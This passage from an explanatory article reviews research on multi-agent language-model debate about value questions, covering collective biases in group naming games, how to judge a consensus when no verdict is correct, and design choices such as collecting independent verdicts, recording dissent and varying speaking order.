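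Interaction can reverse individual models' preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations of different sizes choosing between two words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

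Critics have objected that such results can't be distinguished from models repeating what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective biases, which appear even when individual agents have none. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a norm must be something that could have turned out otherwise, so a word that every large population chooses is "social scaffolding" and not a norm.

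The game rewards matching and the players give no reasons, so it is a poor model of moral argument. But it shows that a population can agree unanimously on something its members would not have chosen alone, and that adding thousands more copies may only make the same outcome more certain.

### What would a good consensus on a value question be?

When there is no correct verdict, researchers can't use accuracy to tell a good consensus from a bad one. One alternative is to check whether the verdict stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different speaking order or another run. Another is to check whether the models dealt with the considerations on both sides. A verdict could pass the first test and fail the second, for example if all the models share the same bias and never mention one side's considerations.

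It is less clear that the models should agree on their reasons. If three models give incompatible explanations of how a drug works, at least two of them are wrong, but different reasons based on values can all be good. Model A may blame no one because people can decide who lives in their home, and Model B because brothers get on better when they live apart. A verdict supported by both reasons may be stronger than a verdict supported by one. But the models might disagree if the facts changed, and someone who knew only their shared verdict couldn't predict this. If the brother needed to stay for only two nights, for example, Model B's reason would lose most of its force, while Model A's would still apply.

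Disagreement is sometimes the better result. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the posts that most divided human commenters, yet three models debating in turn reached consensus on nearly all of them. The final verdicts alone would not show that people were split.

### Designing the procedure

Developers can preserve some of this information by collecting every model's verdict before any model reads another's. This takes almost no extra work in a synchronous debate, and it lets developers count opinions that no peer has influenced. Collecting verdicts first doesn't remove biases that all the models share.

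Recording dissent is also easy. A system can report which models held out, which switched and in which round, instead of a single verdict. This record is most useful alongside a self-reflection control, since some models would have switched without the debate.

Varying the speaking order takes more compute because each debate must be repeated. If the verdict changes with the order, the system should report that the result is unstable instead of choosing one run. Averaging over several orders would balance the first speaker's influence but hide the instability.

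Models from different developers can make different errors, as in Vamosi and Forkert's study, but mixing them may help less on questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, under hostile instructions, pairs from different developers expressed mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. But mixing developers made little difference to how often models switched their chosen option. The paper suggests giving models different information instead, though it didn't test this. In the brother's case, one model could read the narrator's account and another the brother's.

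A system can also report which values were in conflict. Wang and Yang's format could be adapted so that each model names the value behind its claim and responds to the value its peer named. Stated values may be rationalisations, so the report would describe the models' arguments, but not necessarily what caused them. For the brother's case, it might read: "Before discussion, one model blamed no one and the other blamed the narrator. Both now blame no one. Personal boundaries conflicted with family bonds. The second model still considers the refusal unkind."
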